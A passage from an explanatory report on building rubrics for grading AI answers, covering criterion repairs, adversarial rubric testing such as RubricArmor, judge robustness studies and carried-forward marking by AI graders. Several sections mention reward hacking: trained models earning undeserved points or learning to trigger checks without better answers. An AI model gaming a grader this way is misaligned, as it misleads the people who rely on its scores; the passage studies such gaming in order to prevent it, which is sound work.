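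How training uses the rubric also matters. The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate answers from the RubricHub collection, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The rubric selected among finished answers, so the model could not keep adjusting its own answers to the judge. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3 and the HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1, but scores on both MedQA and GPQA-Diamond fell by about 5 points.

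In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning researchers compared research plans from a model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0 per cent of their judgements, give or take 5.3 points. Rewarding coverage may do less harm in a research plan than in a reply to a worried parent, because a plan has to satisfy many requirements at once. The researchers also rated the trained model's plans as sounder, which coverage alone would not explain.

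## Writing criteria that a bad answer fails, and testing them

Early stopping and random dropping limit how much a model gains from a weak criterion, but they do not fix it. A more direct remedy is to rewrite the criterion so that bad answers fail it, then test the new wording on bad answers. Rubric authors can do both before they rank or train any model.

### Four repairs

The table applies four repairs to two earlier cases, the man with an eGFR of 25 who takes metformin and the woman whose calf swelled after a flight.

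| Repair | Before | Bad answer that gets through | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the correct value | Gives the eGFR limit for metformin | "Metformin is safe down to an eGFR of 15." | Gives 30 as the eGFR below which metformin is unsafe |
| Require one conclusion | Mentions a same-day scan | "You could have a scan today or rest the leg for a week." | Tells her to have the leg assessed today, without offering a wait as an equally good choice |
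| Join the reason to the claim | Tells him to stop metformin | "Stop metformin, because it is damaging your kidneys." | Tells him to stop metformin because an eGFR of 25 is below the limit of 30 |
| Penalise the likely wrong answer | No criterion | "Your kidneys can handle metformin, so carry on." | −10 points: tells him, or implies, that he can keep taking metformin |

The second repair rules out waiting as an equal option but doesn't limit how many possible causes the reply names. The third answer gives the right advice for a false reason, since metformin builds up when the kidneys fail but does not damage them. Requiring both the claim and the reason in one criterion breaks the usual rule that a criterion should check one thing. The writing guide in *Rubricon* allows an exception when neither part has any value alone, as with the longitude and latitude of a palace. Advice to stop a dangerous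 drug has value alone, so an author could keep one criterion for the advice and add another for the advice with its reason. Judges often credit a claim without its required support, so the author should specify in the second criterion that advice without the reason does not count.

For the fourth repair, wrong answers that models have already given to the question are a better guide than imagination.

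A bad answer can often pass a criterion because of the criterion's verb. *Rubricon* has a language model flag criteria that check only whether an answer states a method, not whether it carries the method out. One such criterion is "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures", and the suggested replacement requires the answer to compute a particular result and report a value within an expected range. In a medical example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that keeps an artery open, and whether the schedule depends on the region. A reply can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" by remarking that guidelines differ between regions, without giving any schedule, but the same reply would fail the criterion "asks for the patient's location".

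A criterion can also be too strict about method. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu et al., 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, a benchmark in which a model helps a physician with four connected requests by searching real hospital records and questioning a simulated patient. The judge checks whether each reply reports the right values, interprets them correctly, properly uses earlier requests and avoids invented facts, but it does not score the searches separately. Du and colleagues reason that a model that reports the right value must have retrieved it, so it gets credit even if it found the value by an unexpected route. This inference usually holds, but a model could guess a normal test result or repeat a value from earlier in the conversation.

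### Naming a wrong answer that passes

A rubric writer can test a criterion without software by looking for answers it would misgrade. In *Rubricon*, the model that proposes a criterion must first try to think of a plausible answer that gets the central question wrong but passes, and a plausible correct answer that fails. If it can think of either, it should drop the criterion, reword it to target the answer instead of the method, or give it the lowest weight.

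"Mentions kidney function as a factor in metformin use" fails the first half of this check because the reply that tells the man to carry on mentions his kidneys. "Cites the American drug label for the limit of 30" fails the second half because a correct reply might cite British guidance.

The first half is too strict if taken literally, because a wrong answer can pass almost any supporting criterion. For example, a reply to the man with chest pain can describe the hospital tests correctly and still send him to his family doctor next week. *Rubricon* gives such criteria a weight of 1, compared with 5 for critical ones, but enough small weights can still outweigh a wrong decision. For supporting criteria, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether an answer can be wrong about the point the criterion covers and still pass.

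Another check is whether any figure, name or citation that a criterion requires is in the question, follows from it by ordinary reasoning, or is common knowledge. If not, a model can invent it, and a judge that checks only for its presence will credit the invention and mark down a reply that points out the gap. The earlier question about savings gives no interest rate, so a criterion that requires a final sum fails this check. To pass, it could accept either a request for the rate or a sum with a clearly stated assumption.

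*Rubricon* is less consistent about prohibitions. Its writing guide recommends criteria that begin "Does not" for likely mistakes, but a later step removes many of them because an empty reply would pass. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend who has eaten peanuts and can hardly breathe. The later step removed seven criteria, including one against encouraging the friend to walk or exercise and one against saying he could safely stay at home. Afterward, the rubric's ranking of eight models' answers was much closer to the ranking from the physicians' rubric, and the rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

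Every sample answer met three of the removed criteria, so those three could not help with the ranking. Removing them is riskier if the rubric will later be used to train a model, because training may produce faults that none of the samples had. The objection that a reply can pass a prohibition by not mentioning the subject applies only because *Rubricon* uses positive weights. If the author writes the same prohibition as a penalty, such a reply earns no points from it, and a reply that tells the friend to walk to the pharmacy loses points.

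### Attacking the rubric before a model does

A language model can run the same kind of test on a whole rubric and repeat it many times. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called RubricArmor.

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
2. The usual judge grades the answer. If it misses any criterion, the attack has failed.
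3. A second judge, who sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones.
5. The usual judge grades the same answer again. It must now miss a criterion, and a reviewer must agree that the change is justified and leaves room for other correct answers.
6. The attacker starts again on the new rubric.

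Let $s(y;R)$ be the share of criteria in rubric $R$ that answer $y$ meets. Let $q$ be 1 if the second judge confirms the fault, and $b$ be 1 if the reviewer approves the new rubric $R'$. An attack succeeds when

$$s(y;R) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q = 1$$

and the system accepts a repair when

$$s(y;R') < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b = 1$$

The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

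In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the continent. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without stating the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repair is to write the correct definition into the criterion. This catches any wrong definition, whereas the continent check catches only one of the many false claims an answer about Paris could contain.

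Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers. In each pair, the rubric should score the better answer higher. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics in the table below, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the model produced the rubric | Better answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.1 |
| *Chasing the Tail*, the best competing method | 74.0 |
| RubricArmor, with faults described but no answers written | 71.7 |
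| RubricArmor, with answers written to meet the rubric but no deliberate faults | 72.8 |
| RubricArmor in full | 77.1 |

Asking the model to criticise its own rubric in the abstract gained only 1.6 points. The attack works much better when the attacker has to write out the bad answer, because the two judges can then check that it passes the rubric and is bad. On one group of sets, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so most of the improvement came from changing criteria rather than adding them.

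The gain varied widely with the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, whose pairs differ in objective correctness, RubricArmor added 11.5 points with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 3.2 with GPT-4.1 and 0.9 with GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 had less room to improve because it already scored 85.4 per cent with rubrics from a single attempt, but that doesn't explain the small gain with GPT-4.1, which started at only 61.5 per cent.

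Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with four other kinds of generated rubric. For Qwen2.5-7B, the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was slightly lower than with *Chasing the Tail* (39.6 against 40.0 per cent), but the length-adjusted rate was higher (33.6 against 31.9), which suggests that less of the improvement came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence against reward hacking is indirect, since they did not measure how many undeserved points the trained models earned.

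### A looser attack and a check on strong answers

*Rubricon* also has a model write the weakest plausible answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer who sees only the question and the answer lists its faults, and another model turns these into criteria. Unlike RubricArmor, it does not grade the weak answer again to confirm that the new criteria catch it. Instead, it compares how stored answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B, fare on each criterion $c$:

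$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

If $e(c)$ is below −0.10, meaning that the weak model passes clearly more often, the system deletes the criterion.

The researchers tested each generated rubric by using it to rank eight new answers per task and correlating that ranking with one from an expert's rubric. The table gives averages over four benchmarks in health, law, finance and other fields.

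| Stage | Rank correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria added from the other drafts and the question | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Criteria added after attacks with weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Criteria added for omissions in a model's best answer | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Misleading and shallow criteria removed | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second full round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

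In the first round, the attack contributed the largest gain. Broader coverage alone helped little, and merging all five drafts produced 103 criteria but a correlation of only 0.402. The strongest competing method, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation*, reached 0.393. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.739 under the physicians' criteria after training on HealthBench questions with rubrics from *Rubricon*, and 0.708 after training on them with the competitor's rubrics.

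These tests measure agreement with experts' rubrics, which themselves contain many presence criteria, so a generated rubric can score well and still give points to a wrong answer. Comparing strong and weak answers wouldn't reliably remove these criteria either. GPT-5.1 probably mentions more relevant topics than Llama-3.1-8B, so a bare presence criterion would usually have a positive $e(c)$ and be kept. The JudgeBench results are better evidence that attacks help a rubric reject wrong answers, because the correct answer in each pair is the one that should win.

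### Damaging a good answer

A tester can damage an answer that has already been scored instead of writing a bad one from scratch. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) did this for HealthBench and for WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. It reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts at random or added irrelevant text, and measured how the score fell as the damage increased.

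Reversals lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to disturb more than 35 per cent of the sentences before the score dropped by 25 per cent. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot, because a trustworthy grader should mark down any damaged answer.

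A rubric should penalize padding less than reversal, though, since a padded answer to a patient can still be safe to follow while a reversed one may be dangerous. But a light penalty leaves room for criterion stuffing. The test also measures the rubric and the judge together. If padding hardly changes the score, the rubric may have no criterion that covers irrelevant text, or the judge may have failed to notice it. The rubric's author would need to read the individual verdicts to know which to fix.

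A more precise version tests one criterion at a time. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 write two edited versions of each. One version removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion but kept the general remarks around it, and the other removed the general remarks but kept the required content. The table shows how often each version still earned the credit.

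| Judge | Required content removed (%) | General remarks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

If a judge credited only what the answer contains, the first column would be close to zero. Similarly, earlier edits that removed the key recommendation from clinical answers barely lowered the total score. However, the 1,000 answers were chosen because a judge had credited them with the required content, and some may never have contained it. GPT-5.5 would then have had nothing to remove, and the remaining credit would reflect the judge's original mistake. GPT-5.5 may also have left traces of the content in some answers. Both problems would make the first column too high, but they are unlikely to fully explain figures this large.

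### Credit only for what the answer supports

Fan and Yoon built a training reward around this finding. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is how well the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage is whether the answer contains the required information or action, and support is whether the answer and the permitted sources back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

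$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{sat}},\ u_{\text{cov}},\ u_{\text{sup}})$$

A lenient judge might give the stent reply 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for coverage, because the reply never asks where the patient lives. The credit is then 0.1. An answer that misstates a study's sample size gets high coverage but low satisfaction. A separate score for how well the whole answer is supported also caps the total, so an answer can't earn a high reward from a few good criteria while making unsupported claims elsewhere.

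The same judge gives all three scores, so it may wrongly infer that the content is there and rate coverage highly too. As a partial safeguard, a small second model reads only the answer and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts the answer should contain. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training. It accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement has not changed.

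The next table gives three small models' percentage of correct answers on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best of three other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Fan and Yoon emphasise the gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO. The gains over the best of the other training algorithms are only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence checks do seem to help. Without them, Qwen3-4B's score on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard fell by 1.2 points, and a related model's score on dental X-ray questions fell by 2.6.

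Better wording alone had little effect. By the end of training on HealthBench, the method had revised 45 per cent of the criteria. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on this final rubric without revising it further, the model scored 9.0 on the accuracy criteria, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. They suggest that each revision helps because it matches the errors the model is making at the time. Each setting was run only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that a rubric revised for one model will train another well.

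### Criteria that a program can check

A criterion needs no AI judge when a program can compute the correct result. For example, a program can test whether a file is valid JSON, whether the figures in a table add up to the stated total, or whether a dose lies within a range, and it returns the same verdict every time.

In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) try to extend this to ordinary rubrics. A language model translates each criterion into a Python function once, and the resulting program scores every answer without a judge. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, the program could deduct points from an answer that recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Searching only for the word "amoxicillin" would also penalise an answer that warns against it, so some versions of the program could call language tools that recognise negation.

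Three language models each wrote three versions, with different sets of tools. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose the better of two answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Health (HealthBench) | Arguments (ArgQuality) | General answers (HelpSteer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Written rubric with a Qwen judge | 52 | 76 | 62 |
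| Best of the nine programs | 53 | 91 | 75 |
| Worst of the nine programs | 40 | 67 | 58 |

The fastest kind of program took 0.009 seconds per answer on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for the judge. Accuracy is harder to assess, because the best program for each benchmark is known only after the test, and the nine differ widely. In health, both the written rubric and the best program did little better than guessing.

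The criteria partly explain this. Each benchmark used only 5 to 14 broad ones, such as cogency or emotional appeal, for every question. A program can't compute cogency directly, so it has to rely on substitutes, and the available tools included measures of readability, keyword coverage and the presence of tables. The essay-scoring programs worked in a similar way and had the same weakness. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving a better answer, and that the rules may miss valid variations or depend on superficial cues. Their results therefore support using code for narrow, computable criteria more than for judging quality in general.

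### Faults that nobody generated

RubricArmor stopped early on more than half of its questions, after three rounds without an accepted change. This shows that the attacker had stopped finding attacks that led to a repair, so the rubric may still have gaps. By default, one language model plays the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If that model treats a false claim about a drug as true, it is unlikely to attack the rubric with that claim and may even write it into a criterion, which would then fail correct answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the second judge can end up in the rubric. Using models from different companies for these roles would probably help, since their mistakes overlap less, but any fault that all of them miss would remain.

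Testing with bad answers also can't show whether a repair has made the rubric unfair to good ones. RubricArmor tells its reviewer to protect alternative correct answers, but it doesn't grade any correct answers to check. *Rubricon* describes a step that caused this problem. A model compared answers with an expert's reference answer and turned the differences into criteria, but these treated the expert's incidental choices as requirements, so the researchers abandoned the step.

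The judge can also misapply precisely worded criteria. In another example from *Rubricon*, a user in rural Nigeria asks whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is available nearby. One criterion required the reply to be correct if it mentioned whether lidocaine is officially an essential medicine. A reply that didn't mention this failed. A second criterion forbade promoting brands, and the same reply lost part of the credit because it explained that lidocaine is also sold as Xylocaine. The system later removed both criteria.

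An author can catch many such errors by keeping a few correct answers with different wording and regrading them after every repair. For instance, the repaired metformin criterion requires the reply to give 30 as the limit. It would fail a reply that says "You have stage 4 kidney disease, and metformin is unsafe at that stage," which is correct because stage 4 means an eGFR of 15 to 29. Adding "or an equivalent, such as stage 4 kidney disease" to the criterion lets this reply pass while the dangerous one still fails.

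## Crediting valid work after an earlier mistake

A criterion that states the correct value can be unfair to a reply that makes an early mistake but calculates correctly from then on. Every later figure will differ from the one in the rubric, so the reply loses all the remaining points for one mistake. School examiners deal with this through a marking rule called "error carried forward" or "follow-through", which gives credit for later steps that follow validly from an earlier wrong result.

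### Method, accuracy and dependent marks

Mathematics examiners award several kinds of mark, and candidates can earn some of them only after earning others. The definitions below come from two documents. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ3 SL markscheme* (2025) is for an exam in an international school-leaving diploma, and *Marking guidance Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024), from the English examination board AQA, explains the board's marking to teachers.

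| Mark | What earns it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| M (method) | A method that could lead to the correct answer | Nothing, unless labelled "dep" |
| A (accuracy) | A correct value or final answer | The method marks before it |
| B (independent) | A correct fact, reason or value | Nothing, unless labelled "dep" |
| R (reasoning) | A clear reason | Varies with the question |
| dep (dependent) | The same as M or B | A particular earlier mark |
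| ft (follow-through) | Correct work from an earlier wrong value | Sometimes a particular method mark |

Several exam boards tie accuracy marks to method marks. Under Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980*, a candidate who scores zero for method can't score the accuracy mark that depends on it. Pearson Edexcel's *GCE Maths general marking guidance* has the same rule.

In one International Baccalaureate question, candidates test whether people's choice of ice cream depends on their main course. They find a p-value of 0.0926 and should compare it with a threshold of 0.05. The comparison earns an R mark, and the conclusion that there is too little evidence of a link earns an A mark. A candidate who states this conclusion without the comparison gets neither, because the A mark depends on the R mark. A rubric with separate criteria for the comparison and the conclusion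 would give that candidate half the points.

In AQA's example of follow-through, a student writes down the wrong matrix and then multiplies it correctly by a second one. The student loses the B mark for the first matrix but earns the M mark for the multiplication and the A mark for the product, even though none of the product's four entries matches the answer key.

### The rule step by step

Suppose a question asks how much syrup to give a child who weighs 44 pounds and needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight, if the syrup contains 30 mg per millilitre. At 2.2 pounds to the kilogram, the child weighs 20 kg and needs 300 mg, which is 10 mL of syrup.

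An examiner who applies the rule proceeds as follows.

1. Find the first wrong value and withhold the mark for that step.
2. Recompute the next step from the candidate's wrong value.
3. Credit the step if the candidate's result matches the recomputed one. If it does not, this is a new error and costs its own mark.
4. Continue in the same way to the end, always starting from the candidate's latest value.
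5. Check whether any exception applies.

SQA, Scotland's examination authority, instructs examiners to check all of a candidate's working, even when a fundamental misunderstanding is obvious early on, because the candidate may still earn marks later.

Let $v_k$ be the candidate's value at step $k$, $v_k^*$ the value in the answer key, and $f_k$ the correct calculation for that step. An examiner who compares each value with the key credits the step if

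$$v_k = v_k^*$$

whereas carried-forward marking credits it if

$$v_k = f_k(v_{k-1})$$

The two tests agree until the first error. After that, the first test deducts marks for every wrong value, while the second deducts them only for invalid steps. Even under the second test, a candidate needs the right answer to get full marks, because starting from the figures in the question and making only valid steps always leads to it.

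The next table applies these rules to three invented candidates, with one mark per step. Under answer-only marking, a final answer of 10 mL earns all three marks. Under presence marking, a candidate earns one mark each for stating any weight in kilograms, any dose in milligrams and any volume.

| Candidate's work | Answer only | Presence | Each value against the key | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
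| Ana: 44 ÷ 2.2 = 22 kg, 22 × 15 = 330 mg, 330 ÷ 30 = 11 mL | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben: 44 ÷ 2.2 = 22 kg, 22 × 15 = 330 mg, 330 ÷ 30 = 10 mL | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara: 44 ÷ 2.2 = 22 kg, 22 + 15 = 37 mg, 37 × 30 = 1,110 mL | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ana makes one mistake and Ben makes two, but his second happens to bring him back to the right answer. Only carried-forward marking puts Ana ahead of Ben. Writing the correct values into the criteria fixes many presence criteria, but here it gives Ana the same score as Cara, who doesn't know how to calculate a dose.

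How a question is divided into parts also affects the score. Suppose each step carries one method mark and one accuracy mark. Under the International Baccalaureate's rules, later work that uses an error from the same part can earn method marks but not accuracy marks. Ana would therefore score 3 out of 6 if the whole calculation were a single part. If each step were a separate part, follow-through would apply between them and she would score 5. The instructions for a particular question can override this rule. For example, those for a question on perpendicular lines allow follow-through for the final mark within the part.

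### Right values that do not follow

Carried-forward marking gives Ana credit for sound reasoning after a slip and denies Ben credit for a correct value that doesn't follow from his work. The boards have several ways to deny such credit. Cambridge International uses "nfww", for "not from wrong working", and Pearson Edexcel marks some answers "cso", for "correct solution only". If a question asks candidates to show that a stated result is true, SQA withholds the last mark from anyone who reaches the result through an earlier error, unless the instructions for that question say otherwise. Under these rules, an examiner would have to check how the calculus student described earlier got the correct $x = 3$ from a faulty derivative.

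The boards don't apply this principle everywhere. AQA gives full marks for the bare answer −29 to one equation, unless the question asks for working. Hardly anyone would guess that number. The International Baccalaureate lets a correct answer in a later part earn marks after an earlier error, since the candidate may have started again by a different route. It makes an exception when the question begins with "Hence", which requires the previous result. An unexplained answer is harder to trust when only a few answers are plausible, as with a yes-or-no question or a short list of diagnoses, because the candidate could easily have guessed it.

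Examiners may also lack the working they need to apply follow-through. *Spec HL Maths Paper 3*, an older International Baccalaureate specimen, required visible working for every follow-through mark. The 2025 scheme drops this requirement when all the marks in the later part are for the answer or working it implies. If Ana had written only "22 kg" and "330 mg", for example, the second figure would be good evidence that she had multiplied the first by 15.

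### Own figures in accounting

Accounting examiners call the same idea the own-figure rule. According to AQA's *A-level Accounting Paper 2 Mark scheme*, a student is penalised for an error once, where it occurs, and not again for its consequences.

In one question, students prepare a partnership's cash budget, which should show an overdraft of £20,400 at the end of July. At 10 per cent a year, a month's interest on that overdraft is £170. Suppose a student enters one receipt wrongly and gets an overdraft of £24,000. She loses the mark for the receipt but earns the interest mark for £200, because that is a month's interest on her own figure.

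AQA extends the own-figure rule to prose, so a student who sensibly interprets her own wrong accounts gets credit for the interpretation. OxfordAQA's *International GCSE Accounting additional specimen paper 1 mark scheme* (2025) does the same. Professional examinations also use the rule. Markers following the *March 2026 role simulation mark plan* (2026) from ICAEW, a British body of chartered accountants, gave no partial marks but applied the rule to calculations.

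### Exceptions

Examiners withhold carried-forward credit when the later step no longer demonstrates what its mark is for. This can happen when an error makes the rest of the question easier. For example, a wrong sign might turn a quadratic equation into a linear one, which takes much less algebra to solve. In such cases, the International Baccalaureate tells examiners to use their discretion to award fewer marks, based on what each mark is for and how much of that remains in the simpler version.

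An impossible result also loses the final mark, even if the arithmetic is consistent. The International Baccalaureate's examples are a probability above 1, a sine of 1.5 and a fraction where the answer must be a whole number. Presumably, anyone who understands the quantity should notice the error. As written, the rule makes no allowance for a candidate who notices the problem and says so, even though that candidate has shown more understanding than one who gives a probability of 1.4 without comment.

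If candidates fail to prove a result stated in the question and then use their own wrong value in later parts, the International Baccalaureate gives them no follow-through marks, because the question had already given them the correct value.

Another exception covers errors of principle, which suggest a misunderstanding rather than a slip. AQA's accounting scheme withholds the mark for balancing an account if it contains an "alien" item, one that should not be there. In the July cash budget, interest on the partners' capital is alien because the firm credits it to the partners' accounts without paying out any cash. A student who includes it has misunderstood what a cash budget is for. A student who enters the wrong amount for a genuine receipt can still earn the mark.

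Copying out a formula shows even less, so many method marks require the candidate to apply it. In an International Baccalaureate question on exponential decay, the general formula alone would earn nothing. The candidate's equation must include at least two of three things: the time, the amount left, and the candidate's own value for the decay rate.

The boards treat misread numbers differently. The International Baccalaureate withholds one mark from a candidate who miscopies a figure from the question and gives the other marks as usual. AQA awards method marks but no accuracy or independent marks for work that uses the misread figure. AQA's example is a student who copies her own result of 12.5 as 15.2, which the International Baccalaureate would treat as an ordinary error. An AI judge therefore needs to know which board's rule applies as well as how to follow a calculation.

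### Whether AI graders apply the rule

Recent studies mostly report how often AI graders agree with people on whole questions or papers, which is only indirect evidence about carried-forward marks. In the largest, *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 handwritten answers from India's Physics Olympiad programme and a university course, along with official rubrics that included carried-forward rules. They also prompted it not to penalise the same error repeatedly. The model marked every script twice, the second time with instructions to work page by page and identify the evidence for each mark.

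| | First round (%) | Second round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the examiner, all 7,058 question parts | 63 | 70 |
| Same mark, where the examiner gave partial credit | 24.6 | 32.8 |
| More than one point apart, all parts | 13 | 7 |

The AI's total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 or higher, and its top five in both rounds were the students the examiners had chosen for the national team. Totals hide much of the disagreement because errors on separate parts can cancel out. Pathak and colleagues list carried-forward errors among the recurring disputes. The model could recognise an earlier mistake but sometimes applied the rule differently from the examiner. The table doesn't show how often this happened, because a part that follows correctly from a wrong value can earn full marks, and examiners give partial credit for many other reasons.

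Other studies describe graders that withhold credit the candidate has earned. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) had GPT-5 mark 342 exams at ETH Zurich. Its total scores explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the teaching assistants' scores. In one script, a strong student made a sign error, and the teaching assistant credited the later items because they followed from the error. GPT-5 generally could not award such points.

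When a student got a value wrong on a chemistry exam at the same university, the assistants rechecked later steps using that value and usually gave full credit. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, compared the assistants' marks with those of an OpenAI model and found lower agreement on numerical questions than on text or reaction equations. The credit given after earlier errors may be part of the reason, but so may the difficulty of reading handwritten calculations.

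In computing examinations where each task uses the output of the one before, grading each item in isolation wrongly fails answers that are consistent with the student's earlier work, according to *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026). An AI grader can also penalise one mistake twice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that withheld several checkpoints because of a single flaw and then deducted more points for it as a major error, which could reduce a proof with substantial progress to 0 out of 7.

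AI judges can also make the opposite error and give too much follow-through credit. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges on 224 mathematics answers by high-school students. The best judge gave the same score as the expert on 37.9 per cent of answers, while two human graders agreed on 82 per cent of a sample of 50. Mao and colleagues examined 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 of them, the two disagreed about how heavily to penalise an error, often because Gemini gave too much follow-through credit.

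One student replaced $2 \sin x \cos x$ with $2 \sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14, and Gemini gave it 11. Gemini had identified the error and noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one, which mattered because the question asked students to prove an inequality.

Part of this gap is a difference in policy. An International Baccalaureate examiner might well have credited some later work on the wrong function. Under SQA's rule, the proof would normally lose its last mark. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge's scoring policy was more at fault than its ability to find errors. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor numerical error and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the substitution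 invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

Long questions give graders more opportunities to disagree in this way. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI models marked physics exams without seeing model solutions. Agreement with human marks (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.66 for Claude and 0.61 for GPT-5.2. Errors grew modestly with the number of marks available, which explained about a fifth of the variance in error.

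AI judges may do better on answers written by other language models than on students' answers. In Mao and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 67.6 per cent of the model-written solutions and 37.7 per cent of the students' answers. A judge tested only on model-written work could therefore look more reliable than it would be in a school.

Rubric authors can reduce the confusion by writing the rule into the criterion. International Baccalaureate schemes use the word "their" to show that the candidate's value may be wrong. A criterion for the syrup question could require that the reply "correctly multiplies their weight in kilograms by 15 mg". Once a judge has extracted the candidate's values, a program could recompute the result from them.

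### When a wrong premise changes the task

Carried-forward marking suits the syrup question because dividing by 30 takes the same skill whether the dose is 300 mg or 330 mg. In other work, the later steps demonstrate nothing after an early mistake. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that relies on Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing every member of one group with a different member of another. The student had defined the links between the groups wrongly, so the theorem was true but proved nothing about the problem. AI graders that added up credit for each item ignored this, and taking a majority vote among repeated attempts did not help.

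A wrong diagnosis has a similar effect on medical advice. Suppose a reply tells the woman whose calf swelled after a flight that she has torn a muscle and should rest, use ice and gradually return to exercise. Because this is reasonable treatment for a torn muscle, the reply would lose only the diagnosis marks under carried-forward marking. But if she follows the advice, a clot could reach her lungs. A more detailed plan would earn more marks and might be more likely to persuade her to stay at home.

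Marking also becomes impractical. An examiner can recompute a dose from any weight with one formula, but no formula gives the right treatment after a wrong diagnosis. She would need a separate rubric for each wrong diagnosis, such as a torn muscle or a skin infection. If a case requires three decisions in a row, each with four plausible options, an ordinary rubric covers only one of the 64 possible paths.

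Valid steps that follow a mistake can also lead to a dangerous answer. If Ana had multiplied 44 by 2.2 instead of dividing, she would have got a weight of 96.8 kg and recommended 48.4 mL of syrup, nearly five times the correct amount. Both later steps follow from the first, so she would still earn 2 marks out of 3. In AQA's accounting paper, a product called Quixo loses £5.30 on every unit. A student who miscalculates this as a profit can earn credit for advising the company to keep making it.

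These marks do no harm in an examination. Examiners could test medical students on diagnosis and treatment separately by revealing the correct diagnosis before asking how to treat it, much as a "show that" question gives the value that later parts need. A student who mistook the clot for a torn muscle could then still show that she knows how to treat a clot. There is no chance to correct the diagnosis partway through a single open-ended reply to a patient, so the rubric has to specify in advance which later criteria stop counting when the diagnosis is wrong.

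## Criteria that count only when others hold

A rubric writer can decide in advance which criteria stop counting after a wrong diagnosis, much as examiners make one mark depend on another. A plain weighted sum counts each criterion regardless of the others, so several research groups have changed how the verdicts on individual criteria are combined.

### Prerequisites and activation conditions

Suppose the rubric for the woman with the swollen calf gives 5 points for using her long flight as evidence for the diagnosis. A reply that blames the flight for a torn muscle uses it as evidence, so a judge could correctly mark the criterion as met. But the points should count only if the reply also names a clot as a likely cause.

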